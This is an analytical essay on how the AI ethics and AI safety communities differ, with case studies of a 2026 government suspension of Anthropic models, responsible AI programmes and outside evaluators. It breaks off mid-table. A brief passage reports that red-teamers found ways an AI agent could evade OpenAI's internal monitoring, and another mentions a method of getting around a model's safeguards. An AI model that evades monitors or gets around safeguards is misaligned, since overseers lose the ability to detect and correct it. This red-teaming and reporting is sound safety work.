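Kasirzadeh has also tried to measure how far apart the two research communities are. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 AI safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field, and again on how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used the scores to sort the papers into four modes, leaving out 19 papers whose full text they couldn't find.

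| Mode | Engages with the other field? | Combines the two? | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Little | Little | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Little | Yes | 72 |
| Critical bridging | Yes | Yes | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | Yes | Little | 32 |

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational (1.48% against 0.34%), while safety papers were more likely to bridge the two fields (2.14% against 1.19%). In their network study, Roytburg and Miller traced more than 85% of the connections between the fields to 5% of papers.

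Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their scoring counts any paper that doesn't discuss the other field as disengaged. That group, 95.4% of the papers, therefore includes work by people who aren't refusing anything, such as an engineer writing about noisy camera images. The small groups are uncertain too. When the two researchers scored 272 papers themselves, they agreed only moderately with the model. Agreement became substantial after they had read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores.

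AI ethics and AI safety researchers both study benchmarks that don't measure what they are meant to, poorly documented training data, malicious use and weak governance. Both also study how an AI system reaches its decisions. An ethics researcher may ask whether a person refused a loan gets an explanation she can act on, while a safety researcher may ask whether looking inside the model would expose a dangerous plan. The two fields overlap most directly on whose values an AI system should follow. Their methods differ much more, since the research behind safety papers almost never involves the public or affected groups.

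Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose five areas for joint work, including what safety tests can prove, the risks of many AI systems interacting, and public oversight of the race between developers. They also want researchers to study how safeguards interfere with one another. For example, methods for reducing toxic language have made models biased against marginalised groups.

They don't examine funding, although they suspect that money and lobbying may be the main causes of confrontation. Kasirzadeh works at both Google DeepMind and her university, which shows how hard it is to study these questions from outside the industry.

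The two camps share some problems but still disagree about power. According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, they disagree mainly about how much centralised control over AI is justified. People who fear losing control of AI may find a few well-guarded laboratories appealing because they are easier to inspect than hundreds, whereas critics of the industry see those few laboratories as the danger. The camps also disagree about timing. The AI Now Institute says companies already have power over resources, research and debate, while Davidson and his colleagues are trying to prevent a future event. Amodei would rely on today's leading companies to keep democracies ahead, while the AI Now Institute wants to reduce those companies' power.

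### The June 2026 withdrawal

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and gave access only to a fixed group of companies that run critical infrastructure. On 9 June it released a public version, Fable 5, with safeguards that passed risky questions to a weaker model. At first this switch was hidden from users suspected of trying to copy Fable's abilities. Researchers objected, and Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days later, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026).

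On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used its power over exports to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic complied by switching off both models for every customer. The directive gave no details of the danger, but Anthropic believed officials had heard of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models could also do.

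According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the warning reportedly came from Amazon, whose researchers had found the method. Amazon invests in Anthropic, supplies it, and also competes with it.

On 26 June the government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls four days later, and Bove (2026) reported on 1 July that Fable was back worldwide. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards and releases for future models. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, called these "the terms of the surrender".

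People worried about dangerous AI would ask what the model could do, how easily its safeguards might fail, and whether anyone could stop it in time. They would count the intervention as a success if it kept a dangerous ability out of reach until defences were ready. Their usual remedy is independent testing, backed by a legal power to block a release. Hendrix (2026) notes in *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* that Amodei had called for mandatory third-party testing two days before the directive. Gyges (2026), in *Did Anthropic Ask For This?*, argues that Anthropic had therefore asked for this kind of intervention. But the directive involved neither the outside assessment of specific risks that Amodei wanted officials to act on nor the legally defined process that Anthropic wanted.

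The result was mixed by the safety camp's standard. The government stopped two of the world's most capable models within hours, which is the kind of authority MIRI's off switch would need. But MIRI also wants governments to agree beforehand on who can order a shutdown and how, and nobody had done that. The directive was aimed at foreign users, so American staff could presumably have kept working with the models inside the company. That would make little sense if the fear were of losing control of the AI itself.

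Critics of concentrated power would ask who ordered the ban, on what evidence, who kept access and who could appeal. They would count the ban as a success only if the people affected could see the rule and challenge it. By that standard, it failed badly. The ban covered cyber defenders in allied countries, and the first organisations to get Mythos back were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The administration reportedly settled a "voluntary framework" for future models in early August, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that the framework had still not been published.

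Think tanks and lawyers made most of these arguments, and they favour different remedies. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, but calls for Congress to require disclosure and allow court appeals. Under secret rules, officials could declare the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election and give it a new model while denying that model to the Democrats. The Defense Department had also been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, so it was reasonable to wonder about the government's motives.

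The Stimson Center would rather spread AI more widely and strengthen society's defences. It cites an estimate that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by six to nine months, so restrictions gain little time. Meanwhile, the administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the budget of the agency that defends civilian networks.

Both camps could support a published rule and independent tests. They would probably disagree again once a test found a real danger, because one camp would want as few people as possible to have the model and the other would ask why those few should include its maker. The episode also weakens the claim that AI companies answer to nobody, since a government overruled one of the most powerful of them in an evening. But the power it took went to a small group of officials rather than to the public.

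### Who would hand over what

Five months later, AI executives argued publicly about a much larger transfer of power. Mills reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and think that in many cases it should. Their reasoning resembles an argument about self-driving cars, that once a machine has been shown to make safer decisions, refusing to let it decide causes avoidable deaths. Amodei had said in February that people would "really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases, though he has also said that people should stay in charge of many decisions even if they decide less well than AI would. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, said the idea of a handover is extremely common among people in AI safety, not all of whom welcome it.

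Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said he opposes AI governing society but often favours AI completing a task such as designing a cancer drug. He also accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", as Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. However, The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans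 to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that he did not address his own earlier remarks.

The executives all said that people should remain in charge, and both camps would agree. Kulveit argues that this may not be enough. A benefits office, for example, could automate its eligibility checks, then its appeals, then the drafting of its rules. Each step automates only one task, but by the end no official may understand the system well enough to govern it. Amodei partly accepts this, since he would slow or stop automation that threatened severe job losses or that let AI build its successors without proper supervision.

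Critics of concentrated power would ask which people stay in charge, since "human control" of a superintelligent system could mean control by Altman or Amodei. When a delivery driver's pay depends on an algorithm, an employer has already handed control to a machine. People in AI safety tend to ask whether a machine deserves authority, while STS scholars are more likely to ask who gave it that authority and whether anyone can take it back. The speakers had products to sell, and Anthropic had gone public only a week earlier, so what their companies build is better evidence of their views than what they said.

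### Remedies that pull against each other

Most remedies for one problem affect the other, and several make it worse.

| Remedy | Effect on concentrated power | Effect on the risk of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Competition law | Could loosen cloud companies' hold on AI developers | More rivals may mean more haste, and companies may fear that agreeing to slow down is illegal |
| Open models | Lets people use and alter AI without asking its maker | Nobody can recall a dangerous model |
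| Licensing | Can protect large firms and give officials leverage | Gives somebody the power to refuse an unsafe release |
| Public ownership | Reduces private power but increases the state's | Could remove commercial pressure, unless states race each other |
| Pause or ban | Stops the leaders from pulling further ahead but leaves them what they have | Buys time if other countries comply |

Licensing divides the camps most clearly. According to Lawfare, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett suggested that developers should have to prove a model safe before release, as drug companies do. Many people who fear extinction would welcome that. But the International Center for Law & Economics warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that even the voluntary review in the June executive order could favour established companies. Relying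 on informal deals isn't obviously better. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) describe how President Trump called off an earlier version of the order about three hours before he was due to sign it, after a call from his former AI adviser. They accept that review lets officials favour particular companies, but think the security benefits outweigh this drawback.

Public ownership could mean a national laboratory that builds the most capable systems, or public computing centres that universities and charities can use. The laboratory would put AI under the control of a head of state, whom Forethought lists among the most likely plotters. The computing centres would spread power more widely, but would also let more people build dangerous systems.

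A pause would appeal to some critics of the industry, as data-centre moratoriums already do. Four nonprofits have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI to freeze frontier development, according to Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. But under a freeze on new models, those companies would keep the chips, customers and existing models that give them their power, and only a powerful body could enforce it.

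How many organisations should be able to build the most capable AI depends on how likely a developer is to lose control of its system and how likely one is to use its system to seize power. Suppose each developer has a 2% chance of losing control, and a sole developer has a 10% chance of seizing power. With five developers who can check one another, suppose the chance that any of them seizes power falls to 1%. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 12% with one developer and 10.5% with five, so having five is slightly safer. If each developer's chance of losing control is 4% instead, the totals are about 14% and 19%, and a single developer is safer. These numbers are invented, and competition might make all five more careless. But two people who accept the same reasoning could still favour opposite policies because their estimates differ by a couple of percentage points, a difference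 nobody can measure.

Some measures help with both problems. Davidson and his colleagues want independent auditors to check for secret loyalties, and the same auditors could look for unintended goals. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers, which would limit the damage from a plotter or a faulty model but requires keeping several developers in business. Courts can review a shutdown without delaying it if the law lets officials act first and requires them to publish their evidence within days.

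## Responsible AI programmes and whether they change who decides

Independent audits and published evidence could help with both problems, but they need funding and someone to act on the results. Much of this work is already called responsible AI, a loose label that companies, funders and governments use for efforts to make AI fair, safe, accountable and socially acceptable. A responsible AI programme can fund excellent research or improve a product without changing who decides whether to build it. Its effect on power depends on who pays for it, who sets its agenda, what it produces and whether it can stop or redirect projects.

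### A label that companies chose

Tollon and Vallor (2025), in *The Responsible AI Ecosystem*, trace the label "responsible AI" to 2017, when AI companies and large consulting firms began to use it as a "reassuring-sounding banner". Research under that banner aimed to make AI products meet people's expectations of fairness, transparency, safety and privacy. The concerns were much older. Norbert Wiener published a book on automation and human values in 1950, and the philosopher Walter Maner coined the term "computer ethics" in 1978.

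Tollon and Vallor suggest that companies preferred the term "responsible AI" to "AI ethics", which academics already used, because responsibility can sound like something engineers can handle on their own by following the right process with the right tools. Ethics involves open questions, such as what justice requires, and answering them may take philosophers and political theorists. Tollon and Vallor infer this from the words, not from company records, but it fits what followed, since organisations had published more than 80 sets of guidelines by 2019.

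A system can pass every check in such guidelines and still be monstrous. Tollon and Vallor cite *A Mulching Proposal*, a 2019 satire by Keyes, Hutson and Durbin about an algorithm for turning elderly people into nutritious slurry. The engineers make it fair, accountable and transparent but never ask whether it should exist. Responsible innovation adds that kind of question.

"Responsible AI" now has at least four meanings: a field of research, a government's or company's ambition, a type of product, and the community of people involved. This ambiguity lets a company answer a question about its product by pointing to its research.

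### Two British research programmes

Responsible AI UK is the larger of two dedicated British programmes. UKRI initially awarded the programme £31 million, the University of Cambridge reported at the launch. A later £4 million brought the total to the £35 million given in Responsible AI UK's *Vision to Reality* (2024). The University of Southampton leads the programme, with the computer scientist Gopal Ramchurn as chief executive. Academics at other universities run some of its strands, including skills and public engagement at King's College London, according to the college's *Responsible AI UK*.

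The money comes from a government fund for making the most of Britain's strength in new technologies. In *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances*, UKRI presents the programme as part of a plan to make the country an AI "powerhouse" and hopes it will strengthen public trust. The programme's leaders choose their own priorities after consulting widely, but they work within a policy based on the assumption that Britain should use more AI. Their budget is also small compared with UKRI's £1 billion portfolio of AI research and innovation.

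Three "keystone" projects received about £3.5 million each. Maria Liakata of Queen Mary University of London leads one of them, AdSoLve, which runs from May 2024 to March 2028. Her team is building tests for language models in medicine and law, and methods for correcting the faults the tests reveal. Responsible AI UK's *AdSoLve* explains why existing tests fall short. GPT-4 did very well on sample questions from the American medical licensing exam, but answering multiple-choice questions is very different from monitoring a patient over months. The researchers therefore develop their criteria in workshops with doctors, lawyers and other specialists.

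People from NHS England and Microsoft spoke at AdSoLve's launch. If NHS buyers refused every product that failed AdSoLve's tests, the project would change what hospitals use, but the NHS would be making that decision. The tests will also have to keep up with models far more capable than those of 2024.

Another keystone project, PROBabLE Futures, studies AI in policing and the courts. Its leader, Marion Oswald of Northumbria University, told UKRI that "a miscarriage of justice is only a matter of time", because one part of the system acts on uncertain outputs from another. The project has produced a responsible AI checklist with the National Police Chiefs' Council. A checklist for police forces is more likely than a journal article to change a purchase, provided that a force sometimes decides against buying.

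Responsible AI UK also funds much smaller studies. In one round, 11 projects shared £200,000, according to its *RAI UK Awards £200,000 Collaboration Grants*. From January to March 2026, Miriam Fernandez of the Open University led a study of AI and the gender pay gap, with partners including the Fawcett Society, a British women's equality charity. Her team linked American data on occupations and on men's and women's incomes to two measures of each job's exposure to AI, one covering recent generative AI and the other using patents to track longer-term change.

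Responsible AI UK's *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Gender Pay Gap* reports that jobs done mostly by women were more exposed to language models, while those done mostly by men were more exposed to other kinds of AI. Exposure among men's jobs was higher in skilled, well-paid work, but among women's jobs it was about as high in badly paid work as in well-paid work. AI may be more likely to replace people than to help them in badly paid jobs. But the researchers found no statistically significant difference in exposure between occupations where women earn more on average and those where men do. British data were too patchy to repeat the analysis reliably.

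The team's recommendations go well beyond these results and also draw on other literature. They include compulsory equality assessments before an employer uses AI in recruitment or pay, and compulsory reporting of how many women and men use AI at work. These rules would change what employers do, but only Parliament could impose them. The Fawcett Society presented the findings in April 2026 at a meeting at the House of Lords, attended by unions, consultancies and the science ministry.

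By August 2025, the programme's researchers had recorded 157 publications, 432 engagement activities and 36 cases of influence on policy, according to Responsible AI UK's *RAi UK Annual Report 2025* (2025). These counts show that researchers were active and officials paid attention, but not that anybody made a different decision. When the programme's new council of international ambassadors first met, in October 2025, one theme was finding "distinct, apolitical niches". Staying out of politics may help the programme keep its access to ministers, but who controls AI is a political question.

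The second programme, BRAID (Bridging Responsible AI Divides), runs from 2022 to 2028 with £15.9 million from the Arts and Humanities Research Council, another part of UKRI. The University of Edinburgh leads it in partnership with the BBC and the Ada Lovelace Institute. The council set the theme in a 2022 call for proposals, and BRAID's team then chose to focus on bringing artists, philosophers and historians into a field that engineers had dominated. One of its projects is working with musicians on tools that would get them credit and payment for live performances.

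FRAIM, a BRAID project at the University of Sheffield, has come closest to changing decisions. It reports that it informed the AI policies of the British Library and Sheffield City Council, and that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee cited its recommendations. The next step is to find out whether the council, which can turn down suppliers, has turned one down because of the policy.

### BRAID's seven lessons

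Tollon and Vallor wrote their history for BRAID, and drew seven lessons from it:

1. AI keeps changing, so fixed frameworks and toolkits need support from monitoring and incident reports after release.
2. People whom AI affects should have a say at every stage, even if they never use it.
3. Narrowly technical approaches fail, partly because they favour harms that are easy to count.
4. Responsible AI cannot last without public trust, which developers and governments have to earn.
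5. Good intentions achieve little without the right incentives and real accountability.
6. Ethics and legal compliance do not cover the political, economic and cultural forces that drive AI.
7. Responsible AI is an ecosystem to tend rather than a problem to solve.

The fifth lesson explains the most about company programmes. Tollon and Vallor imagine a manager who can be promoted only by rushing a system to market over her team's objections, while her superiors gain only from a short-term rise in the share price. Even if everyone involved wants a safe product, the company will release an unsafe one. An ethics course would change nothing, because the fault lies in how the company rewards the manager.

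The seventh lesson is more doubtful. An ecosystem has no owner and nobody in charge, whereas five American companies hold most of the world's AI computing power. Tollon and Vallor do discuss the interests of "powerful actors" several times. But a funder can keep supporting an ecosystem with workshops and fellowships indefinitely without asking any of those actors to give something up.

Artists once helped to change a dataset over which they had no authority. In 2019, visitors to an exhibition by Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen could upload a photograph of themselves and see how a system trained on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled images, classified them. Many of the labels were insulting. Five days after the opening, the ImageNet project announced that it would remove 600,000 photographs of people. Its researchers had already been reviewing the labels, so the exhibition probably hastened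 the change rather than caused it. Removing the photographs also cost ImageNet little, because nobody's revenue depended on them.

### How far the idea has spread in funded research

The two programmes cover a small part of the AI research that the British public pays for. In *Shaping responsible innovation through AI*, Chen, Acur and colleagues (2026) examined 3,287 UKRI-funded social science projects involving AI to chart which AI methods researchers used and where concerns about responsible AI appeared. Machine learning was the most common approach, and generative AI was spreading quickly across disciplines. Concerns about privacy and security, governance, transparency, trust, fairness and ethics had become more visible but remained "unevenly embedded".

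One possible explanation for this unevenness is that some researchers may write little about responsibility because little is at stake in their projects. A historian who uses AI to read old shipping records, for example, has less reason to worry about privacy than a sociologist who analyses benefit claims. Researchers can also name fairness as a concern and then do nothing about it.

Chen and colleagues propose that UKRI evaluate projects from start to finish against six principles: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusivity, responsiveness, transparency and equitability. The first four are the familiar dimensions of responsible innovation. Transparency makes it easier to check whether a project meets the other five, and equitability adds the question of who benefits.

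UKRI could enforce these principles because it controls the grants. It could withhold the second half of a project's money until a panel was satisfied, as EPSRC did with the SPICE balloon. If it uses the framework only to monitor its portfolio, its statistics will improve but the projects will stay the same.

### The American consortium

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, runs a much larger programme, a consortium it set up alongside the American AI Safety Institute to develop guidelines and measurements for AI. By June 2025, more than 280 organisations had joined. The government hosts the consortium and sets its agenda, while members contribute expertise, products, data or models.

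NIST's guidance is voluntary, so neither the agency nor the consortium can use it to stop a product, but it still matters who writes the guidance. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers should learn from past technological disasters, notes that NIST's framework for managing AI risk has quickly become the focal point for industry, government and policymakers. It also warns that pushing aside experts on sociotechnical systems in favour of purely technical ones is "itself a recipe for disaster".

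Serena Oduro of Data & Society, an American research institute, saw this happen when the consortium began. In November 2023 she attended NIST's first public workshop for the new institute, where the proposed working groups included one on Society and Technology. Oduro asked for every group to include civil society's concerns, because bias can arise in any kind of AI test. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025) recalls that nobody took up her request and that the Society and Technology group became one on Safety and Security.

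Oduro and Kneese (2024) argued in *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise* that technical assessments are not enough on their own, because a system's effects also depend on who runs it and where. In September 2024, nearly a year after the first workshop, academics and campaigners were still telling the U.S. AI Safety Institute that its evaluations should include sociotechnical perspectives (Institute for Advanced Study, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders*, 2024).

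In *Troubling translation* (2025), Oduro, Alice Marwick, Charley Johnson and Erie Meyer use the consortium as one of two case studies. The other is the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative, a network that connects researchers with people in government. They argue that research influences policy through working relationships, and that academics, officials and practitioners do not meet on equal terms. Officials often urge academics to "translate" their findings into plain language for policymakers, which Oduro and her co-authors think misses the main obstacle. They recommend existing routes into government that many academics have never heard of.

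The consortium supports the negative half of their argument well, because NIST's staff had put a group on society into their own proposal and so did not need a simpler explanation of bias. It is much less certain that better relationships would have saved the group. There are only two cases, and Oduro took part in the events she described. Even a researcher with excellent contacts can also lose them all at the next election.

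The new American administration then went further in the same direction. In March 2025 NIST told partner scientists to drop "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members, and to give priority to reducing "ideological bias", according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* In May 2026 NIST's AI consortium also dropped "safety" from its name, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. NIST says much of the earlier work will continue, with more emphasis on measurement, standards, investment, security and "economically beneficial adoption".

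The programme still addresses bias. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium* (2026) lists a task group that covers "bias effects" in generative AI. But NIST now admits suitable organisations in the order they apply, which does not correct an imbalance between companies and their critics. The change of government is also only a partial explanation, because the Society and Technology group disappeared under President Biden, whose officials had wanted civil society to take part.

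### Inside a company programme

A company's staff can see a product before release and its managers can stop it, which gives the company's own programme an advantage that no university has. Microsoft's programme, for example, has six principles: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Its *Responsible AI Standard*, whose second version came out in 2022, turns them into requirements for the people who build products.

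Early in development, a Microsoft team completes an impact assessment that describes what the system is for, whom it could affect and what harm it might do. Some systems then need a closer review by the company's Office of Responsible AI, including any that could affect a person's legal position or life chances, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. The team updates the assessment before each new stage of release.

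Suppose a team wants to sell software that ranks job applicants. Because the ranking affects people's life chances, the product goes to the central office for review. The reviewers might ask for tests on applicants of different ages, or forbid customers from rejecting anyone on the score alone. They might also advise against selling the product. Senior managers then decide whether a delay or a refusal is worth it to them, and the applicants have no vote in that decision.

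Such a process can end in a real restriction. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw tools meant to read people's emotions from their faces or to infer attributes such as age and gender. New customers lost access at once, and existing ones had a year to stop. Scientists disagree about whether faces reveal emotions reliably, so the company was giving up a product of doubtful value, but one that customers had been using.

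Researchers have also tried to bring responsible innovation into companies from outside. In RAKE, a project within Responsible AI UK, Marina Jirotka of Oxford and her colleagues worked for four months with Kainos, a digital services company with nearly 3,000 employees. After introductory workshops, project managers spent eight weeks trying out a set of cards with their teams and clients. The cards covered 16 aspects of responsible innovation, each with questions and suggested actions.

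Kainos later ran its own workshops and developed a new way of working based on the cards, according to Responsible AI UK's *RAKE*. The company was a sympathetic choice, since its senior managers already favoured responsible innovation. *RAKE* describes what the managers learned but doesn't mention any contract that Kainos changed or turned down. Clients set the purpose of most of the company's work, so a manager who dislikes the answer on a card may have to persuade the client.

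### Teams cut and promises dropped

An internal programme lasts only as long as the company wants it. Microsoft laid off its entire Ethics and Society team in 2023, though it kept the Office of Responsible AI. Meta set up a responsible AI team in 2019 and broke it up four years later, moving most of the staff into the group that builds generative AI products. Tollon and Vallor list Google DeepMind and Twitter (now X) among the other companies that disbanded such teams after the race to sell generative AI began.

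People who sit with the engineers sometimes have more influence than people in a separate department, and a company can defend a change like Meta's on those grounds. But a reviewer who reports to the head of a product has more to lose by opposing its launch, so the move may bring earlier advice while making reviewers less independent.

*AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 article by Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson in *Science*, pointed out that major companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. But in 2024 OpenAI dissolved the safety team it had set up a year earlier to work on controlling superintelligence, after both of the team's leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, said safety had taken second place to "shiny products".

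Google's promise not to build AI for weapons lasted longer. The company made it in 2018, in a set of principles published after employees protested. Later that year it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit those principles. It also lacked some of the security approvals for the job, so it may have given up less than it appeared to. Google dropped the promise in February 2025, which it had always been free to do because no one else was a party to it.

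Governments made it easier for companies to cut back on responsible AI. In the same month, the United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration, which called for inclusive, ethical, safe and trustworthy AI, and Britain took bias out of its AI institute's remit. Companies that had adopted responsible AI partly to please regulators now had less reason to keep funding it.

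### What outside evaluators may see and publish

In late 2026 two leading AI companies gave outsiders more access. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six staff members at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company compares them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

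OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay a report.

Anthropic's arrangement gives one organisation deeper access, while OpenAI's gives more organisations narrower access. Several evaluators can check one another, and a company would find it harder to win them all over. But an agreed scope lets the company help decide what goes unexamined, and an evaluator with an employee's access is more likely to find a problem neither side had anticipated. Redactions are reasonable if they protect security details or trade secrets, but readers have to trust that they hide nothing else, unless the evaluator can say publicly that it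 objected to a cut.

Delaying a report may do more damage than redacting it. Customers can still learn from a report published two months after a model's launch, but it cannot affect the decision to launch.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power. A bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices and punish it for refusing. METR has no such authority and depends on Anthropic for access. It can embarrass Anthropic, which may be enough to change the company's practices while it values its reputation for caution.

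Outside testing has already changed one company's practice. Before the November agreements, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, who had good access, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports several ways in which an agent could have avoided detection. When the tests began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, the part of training in which a model learns from rewards. It now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. None of the British programmes has reported so clear an effect on a decision.

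This access is also narrow. All the organisations that won it work mainly on the safety or inner workings of AI models, so they are likely to ask about severe harm from the product. Nobody is placed inside OpenAI to find out how its customers plan to use the model on their call-centre staff, or who decided that the launch had to be this month.

### Telling ethics washing from real constraint

Critics call it ethics washing when an organisation uses ethical language or programmes to look responsible without changing its decisions. The term comes from "greenwashing", the same charge made about environmental claims. Some evidence supports the charge. In a 2021 study cited by Tollon and Vallor, Paul de Laat examined 24 large technology firms with AI guidelines and found that only half had taken any concrete steps to put them into practice.

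A company can add principles, staff and completed forms without changing a product, so counting them cannot show whether a responsible AI programme changes who decides. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* urges policymakers to return to the purpose of risk management, which is to reduce harm, and to bring in a wider range of tools and experts. The table lists some evidence that would help to distinguish programmes that change who decides from those that do not.

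| Evidence | Likely under ethics washing | Likely under real constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Results of reviews | Nearly every product passes with new wording | Some products change, wait or never appear |
| Cost | The company gives up only what it was ready to lose | The company sometimes loses money or customers |
| Timing | Reviewers arrive after managers have set a launch date | Reviewers arrive early and can move the date |
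| Staff who object | They leave, or move to other work | They keep their jobs and influence |
| Rules that become inconvenient | Managers rewrite or drop them | Managers follow them, or change them only after outside scrutiny |
| Outside checks | The company chooses what outsiders see and publish | Outsiders can publish findings that the company dislikes |

No single row is decisive, because a review office that never refuses a product may be powerless, or product teams may have learned not to propose anything it would refuse. A company could also manufacture refusals by cancelling projects it had already given up on. The best evidence would be a file showing that managers wanted to release a profitable product, reviewers objected, and the reviewers won. Companies hardly ever publish such files, but an auditor with an employee's access could ask to see them.

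By these tests, Google's promise on weapons seems to have been a real but temporary constraint. It probably cost the company some business in 2018, and the company later dropped it without outside approval. Microsoft's withdrawal of emotion recognition passes the results test but only partly passes the cost test. The disbanded teams count against their companies on the staff test, though a reorganisation can have several motives.

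People who work in these programmes have a good defence. When a reviewer finds that a medical chatbot gives dangerous advice about insulin and the team fixes it before launch, no patient is hurt and the press never hears of it, so the public sees only the failures. Staff inside a company can also act in an afternoon, while a new law may take years. Even a company that started a programme to improve its image has hired people who take the work seriously and published standards that journalists and employees can cite against it. Tollon and Vallor think the charge of ethics washing is warranted, but they agree that having guidelines is better than having none.

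This defence works against the claim that internal programmes are useless, but it is weaker against the claim that they don't change who holds power. The person who fixed the chatbot had no say in whether a hospital should replace its nurses' advice line with one. A programme can also do harm if legislators accept it as a substitute for law. Judging whether it does would require comparing the injuries the programme prevented with those a stricter law would have prevented, and nobody has the data.

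STS scholars and their allies are on both sides of this argument, often at the same time. Besides his post at UKRI, Jack Stilgoe helped to run the UCL survey, which came out of a Responsible AI UK project on public voices. Gina Neff, a sociologist of technology and work, has co-written the programme's responses to government consultations. Bernd Stahl, who has long studied responsible innovation, led its project on generative AI in small firms in Britain, Nigeria, Zimbabwe and Kenya, which Responsible AI UK's *RAISE* describes. Scholars like these have argued for years that experts and funders should not define the public interest by themselves, and some of them now help to choose which research gets funded.

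Smolka, Doezema and Lucien von Schomberg called this position a double bind, but two cases suggest that scholars can take part and still speak freely. Tollon and Vallor used UKRI funding to criticise the British government for narrowing its AI institute's mission and refusing to sign the Paris declaration. Oduro publicly criticised the American consortium after trying to change it from the inside. Neither the government nor NIST reversed its decisions.

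## Does public participation change decisions about AI?

Company reviewers, academics and officials can all improve an AI system without consulting the people who will have to live with it. STS scholars have long wanted to include those people, and inclusion is one of the four dimensions of responsible innovation. If a few firms decide what gets built and which risks count, bringing other people into those decisions is an obvious remedy.

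Jack Stilgoe applied the argument to AI in *AI has a democracy problem. Citizens' assemblies can help* (*Science*, 2024). He disagreed with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who had said on television that nobody outside the industry could understand what AI makes possible. Schmidt also expects AI to bring the next industrial revolution, and Stilgoe answers that such a technology is too important to leave to technology companies. Schmidt may be partly right about what outsiders understand, but knowing what AI can do doesn't qualify anyone to decide for everybody else what it should be used for.

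In a 1990 article on environmental risk, the American policy scholar Daniel Fiorino sorted the reasons for public participation into three kinds, which also apply to AI. People have a right to a say in decisions that shape their lives, even if it doesn't improve the decisions. They also know things that experts miss, as the Cumbrian farmers knew how their sheep grazed. And they may trust a decision more if they helped to make it.

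Each reason for public participation needs different evidence. If the reason is that people have a right to a say, an exercise fails when it doesn't affect the decision, even if participants enjoyed it. If the reason is that they contribute knowledge, someone has to show that the decision improved. Trust probably appeals most to companies and ministers. It is also the easiest reason to abuse, because an organisation can win trust by listening politely at a workshop and then do what it had already planned, which would repeat the deficit model.

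### Arnstein's ladder

Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US housing department on citizen participation, offered a stricter test in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). She defined participation as the redistribution of power to people excluded from politics and the economy, and ranked what officials called participation on eight rungs. The table applies the rungs to an invented hospital that wants to use AI to sort its waiting list.

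| Level | Rung | What the hospital does |
|---|---|---|
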